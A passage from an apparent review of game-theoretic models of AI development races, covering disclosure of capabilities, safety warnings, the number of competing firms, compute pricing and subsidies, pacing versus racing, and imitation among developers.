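The published formula reproduces the switch at about $m=6$. When luck is treated the same way in both conditions, the switch disappears, and private knowledge is safer at both $m=3$ and $m=6$. The switch is therefore not structurally robust, because it depends on how luck is modelled, which is unrelated to what rivals know. Moderate decisiveness alone is a weak reason to prefer openness. The original result still doesn't hold in general, since public knowledge is safer at low enmity and low $\mu$ even when the leader is certain to win.

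### When the loser can cause the disaster

In the original model, only the winner's system can fail. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption too, by making overall safety a weighted average of the two states' choices, with weight $\gamma$ on the winner's. If $\gamma$ falls from 1 to 0.5, the loser's choices matter as much as the winner's.

Risk then rises in all three information conditions. A state's precautions slow only that state, but its rival now shares their benefit. Losers also tend to be less capable and less careful, so giving their choices more weight raises the risk. When nobody knows any capabilities, safety is multiplied by $\gamma+(1-\gamma)(1-e)$. With $e=0.9$, $\mu=1.44$ and certain victory, lowering $\gamma$ from 1 to 0.5 raises the risk from 20 to 56 percent. In that example, whose systems can cause an accident affects risk more than any difference between private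 and public knowledge in the tables above.

The draft adds that the direction reverses under public knowledge when the loser's weight exceeds one half. Emery and colleagues set that range aside because a state that never implements the technology is unlikely to contribute more risk than one that does.

### Warnings that spur a rival

Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the information condition as fixed, but a developer often decides what to reveal. Ding (2026) models one such decision in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*. A laboratory finds evidence that its system has a dangerous capability. A public warning lets defenders patch the affected software, but it also suggests that the laboratory has made progress, since dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects. A rival then decides whether to speed up its research.

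Ding's motivating case is Anthropic's April 2026 announcement that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing", and OpenAI soon expanded its own cybersecurity access programme. Ding notes that public records can't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans. In Ding's formal model, a warning proves only that the hazard exists, whereas Anthropic's announcement also included performance results.

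The rival speeds up only if it thinks the laboratory is probably advanced. In Ding's worked example, 70 percent of laboratories with a dangerous finding are advanced, and speeding up pays if the probability is at least 60 percent. If every finding became public, the rival would always speed up. But advanced laboratories have more to lose from pursuit (3 units against 1), so they are more likely to stay silent, and a voluntary warning is weaker evidence of progress. Suppose that a laboratory's return from warning is worth 4 units before it pays the cost of reporting, which varies between laboratories. If $x$ is the probability that a warning makes the rival speed up, the rival is indifferent when

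$$\frac{0.7\,(4-3x)}{0.7\,(4-3x)+0.3\,(4-x)}=0.6.$$

The solution is $x\approx0.61$. If the rival sped up more often, so many advanced laboratories would stay silent that pursuit would no longer be worthwhile. If it sped up less often, more of them would report and pursuit would certainly be worthwhile. This is the only equilibrium unless the return from warning is so small that fear of pursuit could silence every laboratory.

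If a government rewards laboratories for issuing warnings, more of them do so, but the rival also becomes more likely to respond to each warning. In the example, patching lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points and pursuit raises it by 4.

| Reward for a warning | Chance that a warning spurs the rival | Change in accident probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | −0.020 |
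| 1.725 | 37.5% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 61% | −0.024 |
| 4.2 | 75% | 0 |
| 6.25 | 100% | +0.077 |

As the reward rises, accident risk falls until the reward reaches 1.725, then increases. A larger reward produces more warnings, but the net benefit of each one shrinks, and above 1.725 the extra pursuit increases risk more than the extra warnings reduce it. Above 4.2, accidents are more likely with public warnings than if laboratories had no way to warn anyone. These changes in risk are small because few projects produce a warning, and the inputs are illustrative, not estimates.

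This cap on a useful reward applies under three conditions. A dangerous finding picked at random must be enough to make the rival speed up, a rival that is certain to pursue must add more risk than patching removes, and the laboratory's own loss from an accident must be fairly small. A laboratory with a lot to lose already warns often enough, so any reward makes matters worse. In the example, this happens when the loss exceeds about 140 units, while Ding assumes a loss of 25.

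If a laboratory gets no reward for a warning and its only reason to issue one is to prevent the accident, voluntary warnings always reduce risk. The laboratory is exposed to the same accident as everyone else, so it would not issue a warning that made the accident more likely. This argument fails if a warning also brings publicity or legal protection, or if the patch protects the laboratory's own users while the rival's haste endangers other people.

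Ding also tests a version of the model in which rivals differ in their cost of speeding up. Larger rewards still produce more warnings and more pursuit. In the basic model, the share of advanced laboratories among those that warn stays at exactly 60 percent as the reward rises, because pursuit adjusts to keep it there. With varied rivals, the share rises a little, but less than it would if the rivals' behaviour were fixed. Ding derives the formula for the best reward only for the case where rivals have a single known cost and reporting costs are spread evenly.

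A confidential channel to defenders does better than a larger reward. With the reward at 3.25, Ding adds a private route that reaches fewer defenders and removes 2 percentage points of risk instead of 3. About a third of the advanced laboratories that report use this route. Pursuit after a public warning falls from 61 to 8 percent, and the overall reduction in accident risk grows from 0.024 to 0.159 percentage points. A regulator can therefore sometimes tell defenders about a danger without telling competitors.

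### What a regulator would have to measure

To choose between disclosure and secrecy in these models, a regulator needs to know how hostile the developers are, how much ability matters compared with cutting corners, and how close the leaders are to each other. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model of states deciding when to deploy a risky technology, a wider gap between the leaders raises risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low.

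Decisiveness is harder to observe. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest inferring it from how certain participants are about their development path. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the United States could forecast its remaining development time and was spending heavily to shorten it. For AI, the draft suggests that a race is more decisive if progress comes from running known methods on more computing power, and less so if researchers are still searching for the right method. Developers act on what they believe, so exaggerated claims of rapid and certain progress could make a race more dangerous.

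Historical cases are of little use for calibration. Emery-Xu and colleagues give one case for each combination of private or public knowledge and a small or large gap. In the missile race of the 1950s, for example, Soviet boasts and secrecy led the United States to believe it was far behind, but by 1961 it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, publicly revealed a close race and sped up the American satellite programme. These cases show that both effects of information can occur, but one case per combination isn't enough to show which is more common or to locate a threshold.

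Evaluating a policy on safety warnings requires different measurements: how much risk defenders remove after a warning, how much a rival's response adds, and whether the rival would have sped up anyway. Ding recommends comparing the dates of a rival's actions with its earlier plans for computing power and product releases. He also recommends comparing public warnings with confidential records of all dangerous findings. These models all also leave out the time it takes to notice what a rival is doing. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh include a delay before internal capabilities become visible, and find that as detection gets faster, restraint can first weaken and then recover.

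In a plain-language summary of their paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn against "updating too strongly on any specific model (including our own!)" and urge readers to test its assumptions against real races. The effect of enmity is a more reliable basis for policy than the ranking of information conditions, because lower enmity reduces risk in every condition in both race models. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) examines one way to lower enmity. Developers promise to give away part of any enormous profits, which makes losing the race less bad for them. Suppose that the winner gives away half, and that developers regard the loss of that money to good causes as 40 percent as bad as a disaster. By the paper's formula, enmity of 0.8 then has the same effect as enmity of 0.5. With a capability gap of 0.2 and public knowledge, the leader's safety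 rises from 0.25 to 0.4, provided that every developer joins and trusts the others to pay.

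## How many developers compete and how much computing power they have

Armstrong and colleagues' race model and its successors assign each developer its capability at the start. Real developers have to buy much of theirs, largely as computing power, and they choose how much of that power to devote to safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues study this choice for firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. Each firm splits limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe. Real developers face a similar tradeoff, since a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

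In the model, splitting a fixed pool of industry resources among more firms shifts those resources toward speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Giving every firm more resources also brings AGI forward, but it makes AGI safer when the number of firms is below a critical value and more dangerous when it is above. The critical value is the number of firms at which the expected payoff from achieving AGI turns negative.

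Firms keep racing beyond that point because dropping out would not protect them. Wioletta Dziuda, who co-developed the model, explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe affects a firm whether or not it is in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win. *The Suicide Region* reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which the catastrophe enters every player's payoff and cancels out of the condition for when to deploy. As a result, even a very large catastrophe does not deter any player from deploying.

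### Where the critical number comes from

A small model with invented functional forms shows why the sign of an expected payoff matters so much. Suppose there are $n$ identical firms with $R$ units of resources each. A firm that puts a share $\phi$ of its resources into speed achieves AGI at a rate of $R\phi$ per period, and its AGI causes a catastrophe with probability $\phi$. A safe win earns the winner 1, and a catastrophe costs every firm $D$. If all firms choose the same share and discount the future at a rate of 1 per period, the race is worth

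$$U=\frac{R\phi\,(1-\phi-n\phi D)}{1+nR\phi}$$

to each of them. The bracket sets a firm's gain from its own safe wins against its losses from catastrophes that any of the $n$ firms might cause.

A firm that speeds up also ends the race sooner, and so gives up $U$. At its best choice,

$$1-2\phi(1+D)=U.$$

The left side is the firm's gain from a little more speed. A win is worth $1-\phi(1+D)$ on average, and the firm loses another $\phi(1+D)$ because the extra speed makes its own AGI more dangerous.

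Resources appear only in $U$. If the race has a positive value, more resources bring the rewards closer and raise that value. The firm is then more willing to let the race run, so it takes more care. If the race has a negative value, more resources bring the losses closer. The firm has less reason to prolong the race and moves toward speed. The switch comes at $U=0$, where $\phi$ must equal both $1/(2+2D)$ and $1/(1+nD)$. The critical number of firms is therefore

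$$n^*=2+\frac{1}{D}.$$

It is 3 if a firm loses as much from a catastrophe as it gains from a safe win, and 6 if it loses a quarter as much. The formula is specific to these functional forms, but the reversal at zero expected payoff matches Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result. Unlike in *The Suicide Region*, the size of the catastrophe affects behaviour here, because each firm's own choice changes the danger. With three firms and one unit each, doubling $D$ from 1 to 2 lowers the risk from 25 to 17 percent.

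The table gives the probability that AGI ends in catastrophe once it arrives, for $D=1$.

| Number of firms | 1 unit each | 10 units each | 10 units in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.5% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 23.9% | 21.4% | 22.1% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 5 | 26.7% | 28.2% | 27.3% |
| 10 | 29.1% | 30.8% | 29.1% |

Adding firms raises the risk in every column, whether newcomers bring their own resources or take them from a fixed pool. A single developer is also safest in most other models. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, competing firms that can see each other's progress never stop earlier than a monopolist would. Gan finds that if every added lab brings its own compute and its own hazard, each lab may put less into research as the number of labs grows. Total risk still rises in the calibrated cases as the number goes from one to five.

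### A safer arrival can come too soon

"Extra resources lower the risk" refers only to the risk of a catastrophe given that AGI arrives. In the row for two firms, raising each firm's resources from 1 unit to 10 lowers that risk from 23.9 to 21.4 percent. But AGI also arrives about nine times as fast, so the probability of a catastrophe within the first period rises from 9 to 21 percent.

Whether this is an improvement depends on the value of a slower race. If outside researchers would use the extra time before AGI to make it safer, or if people value the years before a catastrophe, then resources can do harm even below the critical number. If AGI would bring large benefits and nothing is gained by waiting, the faster and slightly safer race is better on both counts.

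Welfare also depends on whose losses count. With two firms, extra resources raise the value of the race to each firm from 0.05 to 0.15. Suppose society gains 1 from safe AGI and loses 10 from a catastrophe. Its expected payoff, discounted at the firms' rate, then drops from −0.5 to −1.1, because AGI arrives much sooner, even though its expected harm on arrival is slightly lower. A regulator who cares about the public therefore can't use the critical number, which comes from the firms' own payoffs, to decide when supporting developers becomes worthwhile.

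### The price of computing power

Firms in that model have a set amount of resources. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let developers buy as much computing power as they want at a price $r$ per unit. A developer that spends $X_p$ units on performance and $X_s$ units on safety obtains

$$p=BX_p^{\beta},\qquad s=AX_s^{\alpha}p^{-\theta}.$$

A developer's chance of winning is its performance $p$ divided by the total performance of all developers. Safety $s$ is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, so $s=9$ means a 90 percent chance that it does not. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the percentage gains in safety and performance from 1 percent more compute. The exponent $\theta$ is the percentage by which safety falls when performance rises by 1 percent. The winner earns 1 if nobody causes a disaster, and every developer loses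 $d$ if anybody does.

Jensen and colleagues find that when developers are identical, a higher compute price makes a disaster less likely if and only if $\theta>\alpha/\beta$. If a developer doubles its compute for both safety and performance, the extra safety compute multiplies the safety odds by $2^{\alpha}$, but the better performance multiplies them by $2^{-\theta\beta}$. The odds therefore fall if $\theta\beta$ exceeds $\alpha$. In that case, cheaper compute makes disaster more likely because it leads developers to buy more for both purposes.

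They sum this up by describing higher prices as good for safety when performance scales faster than safety. The shorthand leaves out $\theta$. With $\beta=0.8$, $\alpha=0.3$ and $\theta=0.2$, performance responds to compute far more than safety does, yet cheaper compute still reduces the risk, because $\theta\beta$ is only 0.16. (A sentence in the paper's introduction also appears to state the condition backwards, but the derivation supports the version given here.)

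Consider two identical developers with $\alpha=\beta=0.5$ and $d=0.5$. If $\sigma$ is the chance that neither causes a disaster, each developer's best purchases are

$$X_s=\frac{\sigma}{2r(1+s)},\qquad X_p=\frac{\sigma}{2r}\left(\frac14-\frac{\theta}{1+s}\right).$$

Both amounts are divided by the price, so raising the price has the opposite effect to the doubling above. Each row of the table uses the value of $A$ that gives an 81 percent chance of avoiding disaster at a price of 1.

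| Loss of safety from performance, $\theta$ | Price 0.25 | Price 1 | Price 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 84.5% | 81% | 76.8% |
| 1 | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| 1.5 | 78.8% | 81% | 83.2% |

A sixteenfold change in price changes safety by less than eight percentage points here, so a modest tax or subsidy might achieve little even if the regulator chooses correctly between them.

Jensen and colleagues checked this result by solving the model at many combinations of parameters, but they did not prove it. They describe their claims as "robust observations about the model's behavior". The condition holds both when every developer can cause a disaster and when only the winner can. It may not hold when developers enter or leave the race, since the model keeps their number fixed.

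### Subsidising one developer

A government or a cloud provider could also lower the price of compute for a single developer. If the subsidy is large enough, the rivals can hardly compete, and the favoured developer can use its cheap compute for safety. Jensen and colleagues find that the chance of avoiding disaster then approaches 100 percent. Unless $\theta$ is low, however, safety falls before it rises as the subsidy grows, because a small subsidy buys more performance without ending the contest.

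This result holds only if the prize is a fixed size. A developer that benefits from better performance even without rivals will keep putting some of the cheap compute into performance.

The most cautious developer is not always the safest one to subsidize. Jensen and colleagues represent caution as a belief that safety is expensive, meaning a low $A$. In their example, the true value of $A$ is 10, which one developer knows and its rival overestimates. If only the winner can cause a disaster, halving the cautious developer's price is safer than halving the rival's when the rival is far too optimistic, but helping the rival may be safer when it is only somewhat too optimistic. If both developers can cause a disaster, helping the rival may be safer however much their beliefs differ.

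Helping the reckless developer can be better because a reckless developer that falls behind cuts its safety spending to catch up, while a cautious one mostly doesn't. A subsidy reduces the pressure on the reckless developer to make those cuts. The same reasoning applies when caution means a greater fear of disaster (a high $d$) rather than a belief about costs. Subsidising the less cautious developer is then safer under many parameter values.

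These comparisons rank subsidies against each other, so the better one may still be less safe than no subsidy. When one developer is twice as productive as the other and $\theta$ is high, Jensen and colleagues find that subsidizing the more productive developer is safer than subsidizing the other or both, but that subsidizing neither is safest.

Inequality also complicates the critical number of firms. In the small model with $D=1$, two equal firms that share 10 units have a risk of 22.1 percent. If one firm has 9 units and the other has 1, the risk is 18.0 percent. The large firm usually wins and is careful because it has a valuable lead to protect. The small firm takes a 26 percent risk whenever it wins.

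Giving the large firm one more unit of resources lowers the overall risk to 17.5 percent, but giving that unit to the small firm raises the risk to 19.5 percent. Two firms is below the critical number, so if the firms were equal, giving both the same extra resources would reduce the risk. A regulator who considered only the number of firms and funded the smaller one would increase the risk.

### Two cutoffs and two reasons to restrict compute

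Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' cutoff depends on how many firms compete and what they stand to gain and lose. Jensen and colleagues' cutoff depends on how compute turns into performance and safety, but not on how many identical developers there are. With five developers and a low $\theta$, an adviser using the first model might recommend restricting compute because the race is no longer worthwhile, while one using the second would recommend making compute cheaper. With two developers and a high $\theta$, they would swap recommendations. The advisers can also agree by coincidence, which would make a policy look better supported than it is.

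The small model assumes that danger depends on the *share* of resources that a firm puts into safety, so doubling all resources, including those for safety, leaves the danger unchanged. In Jensen and colleagues' terms, this is the special case $\alpha=\theta\beta$. Of the two mechanisms, the technical effect of scale is then zero, and only the firms' attitude to prolonging the race remains.

Now suppose that danger depends on the *amount* spent on safety. A firm that spends $z$ units builds an AGI that causes a catastrophe with probability $e^{-z}$, and everything else stays the same. With five firms and $D=1$, nobody races until each firm has about 0.69 units. The risk rises from 50 to 52 percent as each firm's resources grow from there to 0.74 units, then falls steadily to 28 percent at 2.3 units. Extra resources therefore make AGI safer once each firm has more than 0.74 units, even though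 five firms is well above the critical number of 3.

The critical number is therefore not robust to this structural change. A policymaker who uses it is assuming that safety work must grow in proportion to capability work to keep the danger constant. This is plausible if more capable systems are harder to control, but doubtful if the same safety techniques work at every scale. Companies often state their commitments as shares. For example, OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to alignment. Such pledges don't show whether the danger depends on the share or the amount of safety work.

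### Entry and spillovers

Neither model lets the number of developers respond to the policy. If cheap compute attracts newcomers, a subsidy that would help two firms can end up funding five. In the first table, moving from two firms with 1 unit each to two firms with 10 units each lowers the risk from 23.9 to 21.4 percent, but moving to five firms with 10 units each raises it to 28.2 percent. Dziuda therefore recommends limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. In the model, a cautious public project is also beneficial in some environments, because private rivals would respond by slowing down. But the project also adds a competitor, so the benefit depends on whether it can commit to caution.

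Firms can also learn from each other's mistakes. In the two-period model in *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), two firms choose between deploying an AI system at once and testing it privately first. Early deployment wins market share and reveals to both firms whether the technology is safe. When the systems are similar and private tests are imprecise, each firm prefers to wait for the other to take the risk, and fewer firms deploy early than would maximise their joint profit. As the probability that the technology is unsafe rises, the market moves from a race to the bottom to this excessive waiting. When the probability is higher still, neither firm deploys early, which maximises joint profit. More precise private testing has a non-monotonic effect on the likelihood of a race to the bottom.

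Entry is "insufficient" here in the sense that the firms lose joint profit. Choi and colleagues find that if a catastrophe would do great harm to society, and later payoffs don't carry too much weight, it is best for society that neither firm deploys early. Encouraging a hesitant firm to go first could then restore joint profit but reduce welfare.

Sharing safety research makes every firm's AGI safer, but it can also lead firms to race faster, which offsets part of the benefit. Suppose that in the small model the safety work of a firm's rivals can remove up to half of the danger from its own AGI, in proportion to the share they devote to safety. With three firms, one unit each and $D=1$, sharing would cut the risk from 25 to 15.6 percent if firms didn't respond. But they raise the share they put into speed from 25 to about 35 percent, so the risk falls only to 23 percent, which erases about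 four-fifths of the gain, and AGI arrives sooner. Gan finds a smaller response of the same kind. When safety research becomes more productive, labs offset between 26 and 34 percent of the gain by racing faster.

The tradeoff between speed and safety is weaker when customers refuse to buy unsafe products. In Tsoy's supply-chain model, where investing in safety brings market returns, competition generally pushes downstream firms to invest *more* in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. Jensen and colleagues' race model represents such customers with a low or negative $\theta$. Their example is self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe. The case for fewer competitors is therefore strongest for dangers that buyers don't notice or that fall on other people.

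### What company records can show

Some of the inputs are already visible. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that at least 73 percent of one frontier lab's compute spending in 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, according to the lab's accounts. Such accounts, combined with data on other developers' purchases, would give a rough measure of each firm's resources and of how unequal the firms are. Cloud providers can also tell whether compute is being used for training or for serving customers.

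How developers split compute between speed and safety is much harder to observe. Many projects serve both purposes, and legitimate safety research can make a model more capable. Gan's baseline assumes that 5 percent of compute goes to safety. If developers reported the split under a common definition, a regulator could see how it changes when compute gets cheaper, though not whether the developers' systems become safer.

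$\beta$ has the best evidence of Jensen and colleagues' three exponents, because researchers have repeatedly measured how performance improves with compute. But those studies measure test scores, while $\beta$ should describe what wins the market. For $\alpha$, Jensen and colleagues cite power laws on a few safety benchmarks and a 2022 finding that helpful and harmless language models improve similarly with size. A harmlessness score may be a poor guide to the odds of a disaster that nobody has yet observed. They cite no estimate of $\theta$. Measuring it would require systems that differ in capability but have had the same amount of safety work, and a way to tell how dangerous each one is.

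Calculating the critical number of firms requires knowing how much a developer thinks it would lose in a catastrophe compared with what it would gain by winning, and no company's accounts record this. In the small model, lowering that ratio from 1 to one quarter raises the critical number from 3 to 6. A regulator facing four or five leading developers would therefore not know whether extra computing power makes their AGI safer or more dangerous.

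## When developers race and when they hold back

In most of the race models so far, each developer decides once how much care to take, and one of them then wins. Real developers can slow down, watch what a rival does and speed up again. Fudenberg and Koh allow for this in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* and find that a *less* dangerous technology can make a disaster more likely in the long run.

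### Two cutoffs

Two firms each choose a development speed between 0 and 1, which they can change at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and institutional preparedness, rises at a fixed speed $g$ below 1, so a firm at full speed outruns it. While the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. This risk is a state hazard, because pausing doesn't remove it until the threshold catches up. A firm with capability $A_i$ whose rival has capability $A_j$ earns profit at the rate $e^{\alpha A_i-\beta A_j}$, where $\alpha>\beta>0$.

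Suppose that the hazard is a constant $\lambda$ anywhere above the threshold, and that both firms start exactly on the threshold. If both pace, meaning that they advance at speed $g$, their profits grow at the rate $g(\alpha-\beta)$ and they face no danger. If both race, profits grow at $\alpha-\beta$ but the hazard never goes away. With a discount rate of $r$, the two paths are worth, per unit of current profit,

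$$P=\frac{1}{r-g(\alpha-\beta)},\qquad R=\frac{1}{r-(\alpha-\beta)+\lambda}.$$

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when $\lambda\ge(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$. The right-hand side is the profit growth the two firms give up by pacing together. When $\lambda$ is below this cutoff, permanent pacing can't be an equilibrium, because either firm can secure at least $R$ by racing alone. It then faces the same danger as in a joint race, and a slower rival only adds to its profits.

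The second cutoff applies to a leader whose rival always races. Until the rival catches up, the leader's own speed determines the danger. If the leader paces for a while, it avoids the hazard $\lambda$ but gives up $(1-g)\alpha$ in profit growth. The rival's progress hurts the leader equally whether the leader paces or races, so racing is the best reply to racing only when $\lambda\le(1-g)\alpha$.

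With $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$, $g=0.5$ and $r=5$, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

| Hazard | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Equilibrium | Disaster in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.244 | 0.222 | Racing | Certain |
| 0.3 | 0.233 | 0.222 | Racing | Certain |
| 0.8 | 0.208 | 0.222 | Either | Certain or never |
| 1.2 | 0.192 | 0.222 | Pacing | Never |

If better containment cuts the hazard from 1.2 to 0.3, firms that would have paced forever in safety race instead. They then face a 26 percent chance of disaster in the first period, and disaster is certain eventually. The firms' payoff still rises from 0.222 to 0.233, because profits grow quickly before the disaster. The public may lose far more than the firms' profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that racing would be an equilibrium in fewer cases if firms took such losses into account. The certainty of eventual disaster also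 matters less when the hazard is tiny, since at 0.01 the average wait would be 100 periods.

Faster safety progress has the opposite effect, because developers then give up less growth by pacing. At a hazard of 0.3, only racing is an equilibrium when $g=0.5$, both are when $g=0.8$, and only pacing is when $g=0.9$. Safety research can therefore encourage restraint by raising the threshold faster, or undermine it by making it less dangerous to be above the threshold.

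This second result holds in a weaker form if the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold instead of staying constant. Faster safety progress still favours pacing, but racing remains an equilibrium if the hazard rises gently enough, even when safety advances almost as fast as capability can. With a constant hazard, sufficiently fast safety progress always rules racing out.

### What a regulator can conclude when both are equilibria

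At a hazard of 0.8, both firms would prefer that they both pace, but neither can bring this about by slowing down alone. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9 and slightly different numbers. A leader that paces until its rival catches up and then resumes racing earns 0.3396 per unit of initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. If the rival responded by pacing too, the leader would earn more by slowing down.

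Comparative statics give little guidance here. If a regulator raises $g$ from 0.5 to 0.55, the cutoffs fall to 0.45 and 0.9, and 0.8 still lies between them. The outcome still depends on the firms' expectations of each other, so the policy may have no effect, or it may change the outcome completely if its announcement shifts those expectations. When Fudenberg and Koh say that faster safety progress favours pacing, they mean that pacing is an equilibrium in more cases and racing in fewer, not that every such policy slows the firms down. To rule out racing in this example, the regulator would have to raise $g$ above 0.6.

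Whether firms hold back also depends on where they start. In the pacing equilibrium, two tied firms that start well above the threshold keep racing, because they would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. At a hazard of 0.8, they keep racing if safety would need more than about 0.06 of a period to catch up; at a hazard of 1.2, the cutoff is about 0.11. A policy that would keep firms at the threshold may therefore not bring them back once they are well above it.

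The threat of a race can sustain restraint. Each firm paces as long as the other does, and if either stops, both race forever. When racing is a credible response, this works if and only if each firm values permanent pacing at least as much as a race. Patient firms may do even better by taking turns to develop, accepting some risk for extra profit, so an agreement between firms is not necessarily safe.

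### Hidden capabilities

All of this assumes that each firm can see what the other has built. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms whose new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time before deployment. During that lag, a firm can speed up in secret and build a lead that its rival can't undo.

In the example above, the longest lag at which pacing is possible is about 0.05 of a period at a hazard of 0.6, 0.20 at 0.8 and 0.35 at 0.9. Pacing is impossible at any lag if the hazard is below 0.5, and possible at every lag if it is 1 or above. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators inside the firms could shorten the lag. Their model treats a hidden system as harmless until deployment, so it leaves out accidents inside the laboratory. The risk of such accidents would be another reason to give evaluators access.

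### Monitoring and trust

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh instead assume that stopping is permanent and that danger comes only from advancing the technology (a step hazard). Once both firms have stopped, they are therefore safe and keep their profits. In the main example, stopping together at once is worth 10 times current profit, while racing forever is worth 1.18 times. Racing forever is still an equilibrium if a firm takes more than 15 periods on average to learn that its rival has stopped. Until its rival finds out, a firm that stops alone falls behind and remains exposed to the danger the rival creates. With faster detection, every equilibrium ends in stopping.

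Now suppose that each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops. Firms can coordinate by stopping at the same time, each trusting the other to do so, or by one stopping first and hoping that the other follows. Faster detection makes stopping first more attractive, because a willing rival follows sooner. But it also tempts a firm to keep going past the agreed time until it has proof that the other has stopped, and if both firms do this, neither stops.

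The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formulas to firms that each put the chance of a willing rival at about 8 percent.

| Average time to detect a stop | What can happen between two willing firms |
|---|---|
| 3 periods | Both stop at once, or both race forever |
| 1 period | Both race forever |
| Half a period | They may stop; the chance that they never do is at most 90% |
| None | They may stop; the chance that they never do is at most 30% |

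Firms lose this restraint at moderate detection speeds only when they estimate the chance of a willing rival at between about 7 and 12 percent. When trust is higher, faster detection never produces a range in which racing is the only outcome. The result supports building trust alongside monitoring, but is only a weak argument against monitoring itself.

The conclusion of *Racing to Ruin* contains a sign reversal with wider consequences. If danger persists after firms stop, and no rising safety threshold ever removes it, a firm that is level with its rival stops only when

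$$\text{its proportional gain from advancing}\ \le\ \frac{\lambda'}{r+\lambda},$$

where $\lambda'$ is the rate at which the hazard grows with capability. A higher hazard makes the right-hand side smaller, so it prolongs the race. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $r=0.1$, $\lambda'=0.1$ and the gain is 0.3. The firm stops when the hazard is 0.1, since the right-hand side is 0.5. It carries on when the hazard is 0.4, since the right-hand side is only 0.2. Firms that already live with great danger have little future left to protect. Whether a greater hazard restrains developers therefore depends on whether holding back makes them safer.

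### Developers that copy success

The firms in these models look far ahead. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) instead assume that developers imitate whoever is doing well. In their evolutionary model, pairs of developers from a population of 100 race through $W$ rounds towards a prize. Unsafe developers move $s$ times as fast as safe ones and avoid the cost of precautions, but they lose everything with probability $p$. Some developers are always safe, some are never safe, and some start safe and then copy their rival's last move.

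Much depends on how far off the prize is. If it is close, it outweighs anything that developers earn along the way. When everyone is unsafe, each developer then earns $s(1-p)$ for every 1 that it would earn if everyone were safe. Safety is collectively better when

$$p>1-\frac1s.$$

Safe behaviour needs a higher risk than this to spread. Against a safe rival, a safe developer wins half the prize on average, and against an unsafe rival it wins nothing. An unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, multiplied by $s(1-p)$. In an even mix of the two, safety earns more only if $\tfrac12>\tfrac32s(1-p)$, or

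$$p>1-\frac{1}{3s}.$$

If cutting corners makes developers 1.5 times as fast, the cutoffs are 33 and 78 percent.

| Chance of losing everything | Behaviour that spreads | Welfare with no rule (all safe = 1) | Effect of enforcing safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Unsafe | 1.35 | Falls by 26% |
| 60% | Unsafe | 0.60 | Rises by 67% |
| 90% | Safe | 1 | None |

Enforcing safety helps only when risk is in a middle range, which Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone. Enforcement lowers welfare when risk is low and is unnecessary when risk is high. With more than two developers in each race, the dilemma zone grows and the high-risk range where enforcement is unnecessary disappears.

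"Welfare" here means the developers' average earnings. Han and colleagues show that the cutoffs don't change if developers in the race share the losses, but this measure still excludes losses to people outside the race. Suppose each disaster also costs outsiders $h$ times what a safe developer earns. Safety is then better for society when $p>(s-1)/(s+h)$. With $s=1.5$ and $h=10$, that cutoff is about 4 percent instead of 33 percent. The developers' behaviour doesn't change, so enforcement now helps in almost all of the range where it looked harmful.

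If the prize is far off, earnings in each round matter more, and safe behaviour often spreads without a rule. It can spread even when everyone would earn more by being unsafe. With Han and colleagues' numbers, no monitoring and $p$ at 30 percent, a developer earns 1 per round if everyone is safe and 1.4 if everyone is unsafe. Safety still spreads because conditionally safe developers do well, so Han and colleagues recommend promoting risk-taking in such cases. If monitors catch 60 percent of unsafe behaviour, the unsafe payoff drops to about 0.9 and safety becomes the better choice, but developers still earn only 1. When disasters are likely, welfare is highest at an intermediate level of monitoring.

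The recommendation to promote risk-taking relies partly on a questionable payoff. Han and colleagues assume that a developer's risk rises with how often it cuts corners, but their payoff table leaves out this risk for conditionally safe developers in the rounds when they copy an unsafe rival. Correcting this removes the excessive caution when there is no monitoring. Excessive caution remains when monitors catch more than about 18 percent of unsafe behaviour, because developers that are always safe then also spread too widely. The case for enforcing safety when the prize is close doesn't depend on this payoff.

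### A turning point made by imitation

Models of this kind include a parameter for how strongly developers copy success. If a rival earns one unit more, a developer copies it with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta})$, where $\beta$ now measures the strength of imitation. This probability is 52 percent at $\beta=0.1$ and 73 percent at $\beta=1$. Policymakers don't set $\beta$, and it doesn't represent a cost or a danger.

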